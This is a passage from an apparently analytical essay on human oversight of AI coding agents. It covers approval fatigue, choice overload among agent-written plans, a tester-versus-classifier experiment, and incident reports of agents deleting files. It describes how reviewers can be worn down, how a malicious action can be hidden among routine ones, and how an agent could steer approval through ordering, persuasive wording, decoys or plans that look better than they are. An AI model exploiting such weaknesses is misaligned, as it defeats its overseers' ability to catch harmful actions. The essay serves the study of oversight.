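The prediction about the catch rate has the most evidence, though all of it is indirect. Choosing the wrong action for a drone causes harm, and people offered six actions made that mistake more often at the start. But the participants were looking for the one good action among several bad ones, whereas an overseer with a menu more often has to find the one dangerous plan among several that look fine. A person could be good at the first task and poor at the second, because they can recognise a good plan without reading the others. None of the five experiments asked people to mark every option they would refuse, so none measured a catch rate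 directly.

There is almost no evidence on whether overseers opt out of choosing when they feel overwhelmed. Cresswell and colleagues required an answer every time, and in Faas and colleagues' experiment the drone crashed if people did nothing, so people in both studies had good reason to pick something anyway. A fairer test would let overseers reject the whole menu for a modest penalty, such as a delay, and would include some menus with only bad plans. The tenth round of the drone experiment came close, but it gave people no safe way to refuse.

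None of the five experiments measured whether people regretted their choices. The closest measure was satisfaction with Morae's menus, but that study compared Morae with agents that often made the choice themselves. Faas and colleagues asked whether people felt fulfilled by the drone task, but the answers followed motivation so closely that the researchers reported only motivation, which did not depend on the number of actions. Motivation doesn't measure regret, since someone can enjoy the task and still regret a decision. Asking participants one question about regret after each decision, before they learned the outcome, would have tested whether hurried overseers regret choosing from a longer list.

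The experiments also left out defaults. No menu of several options marked one as the agent's recommendation, and no option went ahead when people failed to respond. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately hid the model's ranking of the answers on its shortlist, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues sorted the analyses by their results. Two of the people who reviewed those analyses asked for the agent's preferred one to stand out. That would have saved them effort, but it would also have let them accept that analysis without reading the rest.

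The drone experiment would need only small changes to fill this gap. The AI could show two, four or six actions, recommend one of them, and be wrong in some rounds. People choosing at random would accept a wrong recommendation less often as the number of actions grew. If participants accepted it more often instead, longer menus would be pushing them towards the AI's recommendation.

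## What happens when approval requests keep coming

People who answer permission prompts rarely get the kind of feedback that probably helped participants improve in the drone experiment. A developer who reads a safe command carefully before approving it sees the same result as one who approves it unread, and the damage from a harmful command may not show for days. People may therefore read less carefully as the requests keep coming.

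### Why people stop reading

By the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, the developer moving the customer database has several reasons to read less closely than at the first.

People habituate to anything that recurs without consequence, so they soon stop paying attention to approval prompts that share the same layout and buttons. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that permissions had been a concern at first, but that after a run of similar requests "I stopped caring".

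The developer has also learned from experience, since forty harmless requests are good evidence that the next will be harmless too. Suppose someone starts with no idea how common harmful requests are. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from a run of identical results, the chance that the next request is harmful after *n* safe ones is

1/(n + 2).

The estimated chance that the next request is harmful falls from 50 per cent at the start to 8 per cent after ten safe requests and 2 per cent after fifty. If a check takes ten seconds and always finds the problem, and a harmful command would waste ten minutes, checking stops being worthwhile after 58 safe requests. If the command would waste an eight-hour working day, checking remains worthwhile for almost 2,900. A run of safe requests can therefore justify checking somewhat less carefully, but not much less when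 a mistake could be serious.

Another practitioner in the same study called reading prompts exhausting. Pressure to finish can reduce scrutiny even at the first prompt. A practitioner with three hours left to deliver something said they would read nothing and test the result.

Mitchell and colleagues argue, from earlier research rather than a new experiment, that routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking and that people do not easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. A developer may know that some commands are dangerous and still fail to slow down when one appears.

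| Cause | When scrutiny falls | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | As similar-looking prompts recur | A prompt that looks different |
| Learned expectation | As safe requests accumulate | Meeting a harmful request |
| Tiredness | As the effort adds up | Rest |
| Pressure to finish | As a deadline approaches | More time |

All four causes lead to the same click on "approve", so a log of approvals cannot distinguish between them.

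### Reminders in primary care

Medical software interrupted doctors with warnings long before coding agents interrupted developers. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. Dismissing an alert lets a clinician get back to work quickly, as approving a request does for someone using an agent.

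The researchers compared two explanations. Clinicians might receive too much information at once to pick out what matters, or they might respond less to a reminder the longer they have been seeing it.

The evidence favoured the first explanation. With each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20 per cent of reminders at three per visit would accept about 10 per cent at five. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference.

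Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their launch to test whether clinicians' responses fade with time. Only one, for a flu vaccine, showed an early peak followed by a fall, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped responding to reminders in general before these six arrived. The paper also cites an experiment by Embi and Leonard, in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

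Reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record, so the number per visit is more like the length of a list than a position in a series of approval requests. The strongest result from these clinics is therefore about having too much to read at once, and the evidence for a decline over time is mixed. Even the strongest result comes from records rather than an experiment, and clinicians who received more reminders may have been under more time pressure, which the records did not capture.

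### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested more directly whether people scrutinise an agent's commands, in an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

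Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier, a model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The remaining figures in this table are calculated from the number of commands on which testers and the classifier disagreed, which Anthropic also reports.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
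|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. They helped least with the commands the classifier missed, perhaps because the danger in those commands was harder for both to detect.

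The comparison does not count false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands its classifier would have blocked in these sessions, though it says auto mode also matched or beat manual review in its other tests.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

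### How much of the failure is fatigue

Even early in a session, testers approved 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. If all of them had stayed as alert as the early group, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the overall failure. It matters much more for a person deep into a long session, when the refusal rate for dangerous commands falls from 17 to 5 per cent, a drop of over two-thirds.

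The low starting point has several possible explanations. Some testers may have clicked through thousands of prompts in earlier jobs and brought the habit with them. In that case, habituation explains more of the failure than the decline within one session suggests. The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs or part of a real project. A developer whose own customer records are at stake would probably read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual, or might hurry to finish the coding task. The testers' skills are also uncertain, because Anthropic calls them testers in its article and "paid developers" in a chart.

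Fatigue may not explain all of the fall in refusals during the session. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If it did not, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Suppose that, however long they work, half the testers read closely enough to refuse 30 per cent of dangerous commands and the other half refuse 4 per cent. The early rate would be 17 per cent. If nearly all the careful readers finished before their fiftieth prompt, the late rate would be about 5 per cent, even if nobody had tired. Such complete sorting is unlikely, but partial sorting could explain some of the fall. A change in the commands probably does not explain it, because the late ones were no harder for the classifier to recognise.

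Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. But Anthropic decided what the testers would see and which results to publish, and a different task or a group with more at stake might have produced a much smaller gap.

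### When harmful requests are common

People refused far more in two other tests. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry oversaw an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Some of the agent's actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

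| | Requests per session | Requests that deserved refusal | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | Varied, with more than 50 for some | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters's players | About 10 | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 18 | 39% (7 of 18) | 59.6% |

These differences fit the idea that people look harder when they expect to find a problem. Players of the game knew that some commands were threats, and they missed only 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive ones. Wauters points out that threats are much rarer in ordinary work.

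However, the three tests differ in too many ways for expectations to explain the whole gap. Some players caught threats by blocking nearly everything. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. In Yan's test, whether to allow an unrequested action was partly a matter of taste. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action individually, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

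Another group in Yan's experiment provides a small test of whether fewer requests lead to more scrutiny. For this group, a model automatically approved eight actions and left the other ten for review, including all seven unrequested ones. People in this group refused 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, slightly less than people who reviewed all 18 actions. The sessions were probably too short to tire anyone, since people who reviewed every action spent about two minutes in total on their decisions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any cut in the number of prompts will make people read the rest more carefully.

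### What approval rates leave out

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click reflexively.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are careless. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 commands are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only those ten and approves 99 per cent. A person who reads nothing and refuses 3 per cent at random has a lower approval rate, 97 per cent, but approves almost all of the harmful commands. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. If it is comparable with the later figure, the refusal rate has more than halved. Users could have become less careful, or the agent's requests could have become safer.

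The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous. It shows that users do not simply approve whatever the agent proposes, but they may reject plans more often than commands either because they see plans less often or because the two kinds of request differ. A user who rejects a plan may just want a backup step added, and can say so before any work has begun, whereas rejecting a command interrupts work that the user has already agreed to. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having an agent present short plans as often as it now presents commands, and checking whether the rejection rate falls towards 3 per cent.

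### What practitioners report about themselves

Software practitioners describe themselves as much more careful than Anthropic's testers. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully and 33.6 per cent skim them. Some look only at part of a request, such as the file it names. About 70 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions.

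Of the volunteers, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because the volunteers were judging themselves. They may also have had unusually strong views about permissions. Fatigue is not the only explanation, since 31.8 per cent said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. That may be reasonable if the agent really has made few mistakes.

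More than three-quarters of practitioners (76.6 per cent) said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If they do, they could approve most requests and still catch most of the dangerous ones, because they would skim routine commands and read dangerous ones carefully. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to catch the dangerous command, even though the danger was clear. Either practitioners overestimate how careful they are, or they protect their own projects better than hired testers protect someone else's. An experiment on developers' own code, with backups, could settle which is true.

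### Switching the prompts off

Many overseers opt out of the requests. Besides the 62 per cent of Claude Code users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, Anthropic reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

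Yan's participants were far less willing to give up approval requests. Before the simulated day began, one group set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. These people had not yet seen any of the agent's requests, whereas many Claude Code users had seen hundreds. The difference is consistent with people wanting to decide each case at first and giving up after enough interruptions. But Yan's participants and the Claude Code users also did different work, and no one followed the same users from their first approval request until they turned the requests off.

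Some users have better reasons than fatigue for switching prompts off. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer whose agent works on a disposable copy of the database risks little by switching prompts off. The usage figures do not distinguish this developer from one whose agent works on live customer records without prompts.

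### Reports of damaged files

Harm from missed or missing reviews sometimes becomes public. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly from GitHub, social media and product forums, between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports comprised 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

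Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. A few had both problems. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218, so the user's review was often only one of several safeguards that failed.

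The 31 uninformative prompts matter because fatigue cannot explain them. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Even a well-rested developer who reads every word of the prompt would miss harmful code in the script.

Zhong and colleagues say that users approve everything automatically because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. One user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. That user wanted to finish a blocked job, which is not quite the same as being worn down by requests.

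The reports cannot show how much riskier it is to switch prompts off, because there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Automatic approval appears in 28 per cent of the reports, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The similarity of these figures does not establish that the extra risk is small, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and people who describe an accident may not mention their settings. The reports do show that the harm can be lasting. Among those that make clear whether the user recovered, 40 per cent involved files or secrets that the user could not fully get back.

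### A model of limited attention

If each request uses up some attention, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. *Oversight Has a Capacity* works this out with a simulated reviewer. An AI model gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, and the system sends any action above a chosen threshold to the reviewer and lets the rest proceed. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of requests handled so far, *ℓ*:

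r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests, and then reliability drops by two percentage points with each further request. It falls to 50 per cent at the fiftieth request and reaches its minimum of 20 per cent at the sixty-fifth.

The simulation uses 125 actions that the paper's author labelled by hand. Of these, 83 count as dangerous, meaning they should have required at least approval. The safest threshold for requesting approval lies between the extremes, because a high one lets dangerous actions skip review and a low one wears the reviewer out.

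| Reviewer's capacity | Actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the decline by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests and the system sends 88 per cent of routine actions for review, a malicious action that follows 50 routine ones gets through 40 per cent of the time. If the system sends only 26 per cent, the reviewer is still fresh after 50 routine actions and always catches the malicious one. The reviewer then starts to miss malicious actions only after more than about 100 routine ones.

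No human subjects took part. The paper's author chose the shape and speed of the decline, and the paper acknowledges that its main result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. The disagreement it reports about which actions are risky is between three AI personas. One, told to be pragmatic, called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while a cautious one called 45 safe.

In Anthropic's experiment, people caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on, which is hard to reconcile with the model's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches them all. Suppose instead that an overseer's catch rate falls steadily from 17 to 5 per cent over the first 50 requests and then stays there. One of a day's 1,000 commands is harmful, and it is equally likely to come at any point. An overseer who reviews all 1,000 has a 5.3 per cent chance of catching it. If a filter passes on only 50 commands and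 has a 90 per cent chance of including the harmful one, the overseer's chance rises to 9.9 per cent. Asking less often is still safer, as the model predicts, but the harmful command gets through at least nine times in ten either way, because even a fresh overseer misses most harmful commands.

### Telling a long menu from a long stream

Choice overload should appear at the first request, whereas approval fatigue should develop over the session. People who choose from a large set often notice the difficulty, and some regret their choice, but an overseer who approves the sixtieth command without reading it may notice nothing. Yan's participants reported similar levels of control whichever permission system they used, although one system let through clearly more unrequested actions than review of every action did. Regret and ratings of difficulty would therefore be poor measures of approval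 fatigue.

The experiments described so far varied either the number of options in a request or, less carefully, the number of requests before it. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can compare two plans per request with four over a long session, but has to vary the position of the harmful plan independently of the number of plans. Each person would see one harmful plan, randomly placed at either the third or the fifty-third request. They would see only one because finding it could make them more careful afterwards. Everyone would have to complete the whole session, so that fast clickers were not overrepresented among the people who saw the harmful plan late.

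This design could also show whether long menus speed up fatigue. If they do, the catch rate should fall further over the session with four plans than with two.

The study would need about 100 people in each of the four groups to detect a fall in the catch rate as large as the one in Anthropic's experiment, from 17 to 5 per cent. It would need about twice as many to detect an equally large difference between the falls for the two menu lengths. Participants would also need something to lose, such as part of their pay, so that they catch more harmful plans at the start. If they caught only 17 per cent, the rate would have little room to fall, and even a strong effect of menu length could be hard to see.

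Giving half the participants a rest before the late harmful plan would help identify the cause of any decline, because a break should help people who are tired but gives them no new reason to expect a harmful plan.

Four-plan requests also contain twice as much to read as two-plan requests, so after 50 requests one group has seen 200 plans and the other 100. A steeper decline in catch rates with four plans might reflect the extra reading. To check this, the experimenter could allow the same time per plan and show some of the four-plan group the harmful plan after 25 requests. These people would have seen 100 plans, as many as the two-plan group sees in 50 requests, and spent as long on them. If catch rates had fallen equally in both groups, the amount of reading would be the likely cause. A bigger fall in the two-plan group, which had answered twice as many requests, would point to the repeated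 act of approving.

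## How plans written by an agent differ from goods on a shelf

An agent's plans differ from the goods in consumer experiments in several ways, some of which probably make choice overload more likely and some less. Researchers have measured several of these differences, but nobody seems to have run the same experiment with both plans and goods while varying the number of options, so we mostly have to infer how each difference affects overload.

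### A plan can be wrong

A database migration plan that leaves out the backup is worse than one that includes it, whatever the overseer's tastes. Spotting such a flaw makes the overseer's choice easier. For example, a developer who notices that two of three plans would lose the latest orders has only one left to consider.

Flaws that are hard to see have the opposite effect, because the overseer has to read every plan closely to find them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested people on requests with such flaws in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

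Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People who saw only a short description of each action approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. People who also saw the exact details, the user's rule and a log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5 per cent, but their median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. People who saw the same facts arranged to show the combined effect of those steps approved 24.2 per cent, though the further drop could be due to chance.

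Judging four plans at 39 seconds each would take more than two and a half minutes. Overload could therefore begin with far fewer plans than jams. However, Hossain and colleagues showed people one request at a time, rather than several to choose from.

A plan is only a description of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. A developer who carefully compares four plans may pick the best description and still not know which commands the agent will run.

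### Choosing on behalf of others

If the move loses orders, customers suffer along with the developer. Research on choosing for others suggests that a decision like this may cause less overload than choosing a chocolate for oneself, even though it sounds more stressful. *Effects of Self–Other Decision Making on Regulatory Focus and Choice Overload* (Polman, 2012) reports six studies. People were less satisfied after choosing from many options than from few when they chose for themselves, but more satisfied when they chose for someone else. Polman attributes this to people concentrating on avoiding mistakes when they choose for themselves and on what there is to gain when they choose for others.

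Polman and Vohs (2016) later proposed that choosing for others also takes less self-control. The Wisconsin School of Business describes one of their experiments, in which 450 adults considered ten imaginary situations. People who chose for someone else enjoyed it more and found it less draining than people who chose for themselves.

An overseer might therefore find a long menu less burdensome when other people bear the consequences. Consumer researchers would measure that as less overload. It could also lower the catch rate, because someone who concentrates on what a plan might achieve may look less carefully for what it might destroy. Both effects are inferred, and the comparison is loose, since a developer who moves a database for customers is also trying to finish their own task.

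An employer may later ask why the overseer approved a plan. Scheibehenne and colleagues found signs that having to give reasons causes overload, so overload is probably more likely with an agent's plans than with goods on a shelf. The agent can ease the burden by writing the reasons itself, but that gives the overseer a ready excuse to approve the recommended plan without checking it.

### Several plans from one author

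When one agent writes all the plans a person chooses from, a single misunderstanding can affect every plan. A shop usually stocks goods from many makers, so a fault at one factory affects only some of its stock.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error recurs when it answers the same question again. Fifteen models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The researchers split each answer's error into a part shared by all of that model's answers to the question and a part unique to that answer. For the median model, the shared part accounted for 90.6 per cent of the variance.

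Averaging 30 answers from the same model therefore cut the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If the answers' errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have cut it by 74 to 79 per cent. Making the models' sampling more random changed the error by at most about 1 per cent. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model made the answers 93 per cent less spread out but did not reduce the error they shared. Agreement among an agent's plans may likewise be poor evidence that they are right.

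The models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and they estimated quantities rather than writing plans. Each model also produced its answers separately, whereas an agent writing a menu of plans can see its first plan and make the second one different. The result is most relevant to mistakes the agent does not know it is making, such as a wrong belief about which server holds the live data, because it cannot deliberately vary those.

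Shared errors were less common in an experiment on code. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examined formal specifications, precise statements of what a program should do. When a model wrote two specifications for the same task and both were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25 per cent of the time on one set of tasks and 10 per cent on another. The rates fell to 22 and 6 per cent when the model wrote the two in different formal languages. Most pairs of wrong specifications therefore disagreed, so someone who compared them could have seen that at least one was wrong.

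Asking another company's model for one of the plans might help, but different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or underlying design. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 per cent compared with using each model alone, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

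An agent that writes every option can also give them all the same slant. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models for five ranked recommendations on matters such as careers, investments and what to study. Three-quarters of the lists included something related to AI, usually in first place. The researchers do not call this result a bias, because nobody can say how often AI ought to appear. Still, a person who carefully compared all five items would learn nothing about the options the model tends to leave out.

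Shared mistakes and biases in an agent's plans probably make overload a little more likely, because near-identical plans add reading without adding real alternatives. Their main effect is to reduce how much an overseer gains from a longer list.

### Order, wording and recommendations

Shops arrange their shelves to influence what people buy, but an agent has more control than most shopkeepers. It decides how many plans to show and in what order, writes every description and can mark one as recommended.

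Developers can rely heavily on order even with only two options. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave developers a code editor extension that suggested two ways to complete the code they were writing, one above the other in random order. Over three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices and took the top suggestion 86 per cent of the time. If order had made no difference, they would have taken it about half the time. If some choices went to the top suggestion regardless of its content and the rest depended only on merit, order would account for 72 per cent of all choices.

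Users pressed one key to accept the top suggestion and two to accept the bottom one. Chi and colleagues doubt that people were simply choosing the easier key, because the median user spent six seconds before accepting the top suggestion and nine before accepting the bottom one. But six seconds may be just long enough to read one suggestion and find it acceptable. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) discards every record in which the developer accepted the first suggestion because of this possibility.

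Taking the first acceptable option is sensible for a few lines of code that are easy to undo, but it is a poor way to choose a plan for a live database. Developers may well choose such a plan more carefully.

Wording had a much larger effect than order in two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or an AI chatbot, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Someone choosing at random would therefore have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

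| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| First in the list, and the chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| As above, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

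Order may have mattered less here than in the code editor because readers have firm tastes in books, while two completions of the same line can be almost interchangeable. An agent's plans probably fall between the two.

People did not seem to mind the persuasion. They rated the chatbots more highly than the search page, and when offered a dollar in exchange for the book, they kept it about as often whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. So if overseers were highly satisfied with their choices and had few regrets, that would be weak evidence that they had chosen freely or well.

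Salvi and colleagues instructed their chatbots to persuade. A coding agent normally has no sponsor, but it writes the argument for the plan it recommends. An overseer who sees two sentences about each plan has little else to judge it by.

People can be steered towards a harmful option even when the menu is short. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions with four options, one of them good for the person and three harmful. People rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, they switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases after talking to a chatbot with a hidden aim, compared with 12.8 per cent after a neutral one. Most people found the chatbot with the hidden aim helpful.

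Whoever writes a menu can also influence the choice with a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than plan A but not clearly worse than plan B, which makes plan A look better. Marketing researchers have often found this effect with goods. An agent could create a decoy by accident if it padded a menu with a weaker version of the plan it recommends. Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Sabour and colleagues tested decoys. However, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that well-known choice biases persist when people decide through a chatbot, so decoys may work there too. Someone who wants a harmful plan approved could also overload the reviewer on purpose.

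Relying on the agent's order or recommendation makes sense if the agent has good reasons for it, but sometimes the only reason may be the order in which the agent met the options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), language models choosing from long lists, including some of 160 items, favoured items near the front. *The Default Trap* (2026) describes agents that had to pick one account from a list. When the researchers reversed the list, the share of runs in which the agent picked a particular account by default fell by 63 to 98 percentage points. A stated priority strongly controlled the choice in either order, so list order mattered mainly when the agent had no other basis for choosing.

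Other tests found little effect of order. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended the first of five hotels only 2 to 4 percentage points more often than those lower on the list, although one model favoured the first by about 26 points. Order may affect people more. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that people choosing from 48 songs favoured early positions far more than most language models did.

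A clear recommendation should make choosing from a long menu feel easier and lead fewer overseers to put off the decision. But it could also lead more of them to accept the default, which is another sign of choice overload.

### More plans on request

A shop has limited shelf space, whereas an agent can write another ten plans in a minute or so. Almost all the extra work created by a longer list falls on the person who reads it. A longer list need not overload an overseer who stops at the first plan that is good enough. But someone who knows that more plans are always available may keep asking for them, much as travellers with weeks to spare seem to hold out for an ideal flight.

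An overseer can also ask for changes to a plan. A developer who likes a plan but wants a backup can ask the agent to add one, whereas a shopper who likes a jam but finds it too sweet has to look for another. This probably makes overload less likely, because no plan has to be right in every respect and rejecting them all can lead to a better one. It should also reduce regret, as long as the overseer changes their mind before the agent does something irreversible.

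However, revision only helps with problems the overseer has noticed. Each revised plan also needs another review, so a developer who goes through five rounds avoids choosing from a long list of plans but has to answer repeated approval requests.

### Picking the plan that looks best

A longer menu is more likely to contain a very good plan. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026) notes that if people could evaluate every option without any time or effort, adding options could never make their best available result worse. But overseers make mistakes, so whether a longer menu helps them depends on how well they can recognise a good plan.

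Suppose the quality of the plans follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the overseer's judgement of each plan equals its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. The overseer picks the plan that looks best. Its true quality then exceeds that of a randomly chosen plan by an average of

m × q² / √(q² + e²),

where *q* is the standard deviation of quality, *e* is the standard deviation of the errors, and *m* is the average height of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 3 plans *m* is 0.85, and for 12 it is 1.63.

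When *q* and *e* are both 1, the overseer's errors are as large as the real differences between plans. The chosen plan is still 0.60 standard deviations better than a random one when there are 3 plans, and 1.15 better, nearly twice as much, when there are 12.

The overseer also overrates the chosen plan by the same amounts, because a plan looks best partly because it is good and partly because errors in judging it happen to favour it. With 12 plans, the chosen one looks 2.30 standard deviations better than average but is only 1.15 better. An overseer with more plans to choose from could therefore get a better plan and still be more disappointed with it. An experiment that measured only disappointment would count this as overload.

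The benefit depends on the assumptions, as the invented cases below show. Each figure is how much better the chosen plan is than a random one, in standard deviations of quality.

| Assumption | 3 plans | 12 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Errors as large as the differences in quality | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| The same total reading time for both menus | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 90.6 per cent of the variance in quality shared by all plans | 0.08 | 0.15 |
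| One plan in 20 looks perfect but is only average | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Worse plans have the better presentation | −0.30 | −0.58 |
| One plan in 20 looks perfect but is very harmful | −0.41 | −3.47 |

If total reading time is fixed, an overseer with 12 plans has a quarter as long to read each one as an overseer with 3, and the variance of the errors is four times as large. Under this assumption, 12 plans are still slightly better than 3, but the benefit peaks at about 8 and is smaller with 48 than with 3. The curve resembles the one Zhang and Xu proposed for consumers, but here it comes from hurried judgement rather than the unpleasantness of comparing.

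The figure used in the case with shared quality comes from the Fermi questions. If the plans on a menu share almost all their strengths and weaknesses, a person gains little by choosing well among them. Nobody has measured the corresponding figure for plans, and it could be much lower.

An overseer can also choose badly when their errors in judging plans are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous. In the table, one plan in 20 looks perfect but is only average, and the overseer picks it whenever it appears. The chance that at least one such plan appears is 14 per cent with 3 plans, 46 per cent with 12 and 95 per cent with 60. With 60 plans, the overseer does hardly better than someone picking at random. The models' answers to the Fermi questions had heavy-tailed errors. The median answer was wrong by a factor of about 70, and the worst by 142 orders of magnitude. It is unknown whether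 overseers' judgements of plans have similarly heavy tails.

An agent can also produce plans that look better than they are. This could happen if developers trained it on people's approvals, which depend on a plan's appearance as well as its quality. Equal polish on every plan would not change which one the overseer chooses, but uneven polish could lead the overseer to choose a worse one. The table assumes that the overseer's errors vary twice as much as quality and have a correlation of −0.75 with it, so the worst plans tend to look best. Choosing the plan that looks best is then worse than choosing at random, and a longer menu makes it worse still.

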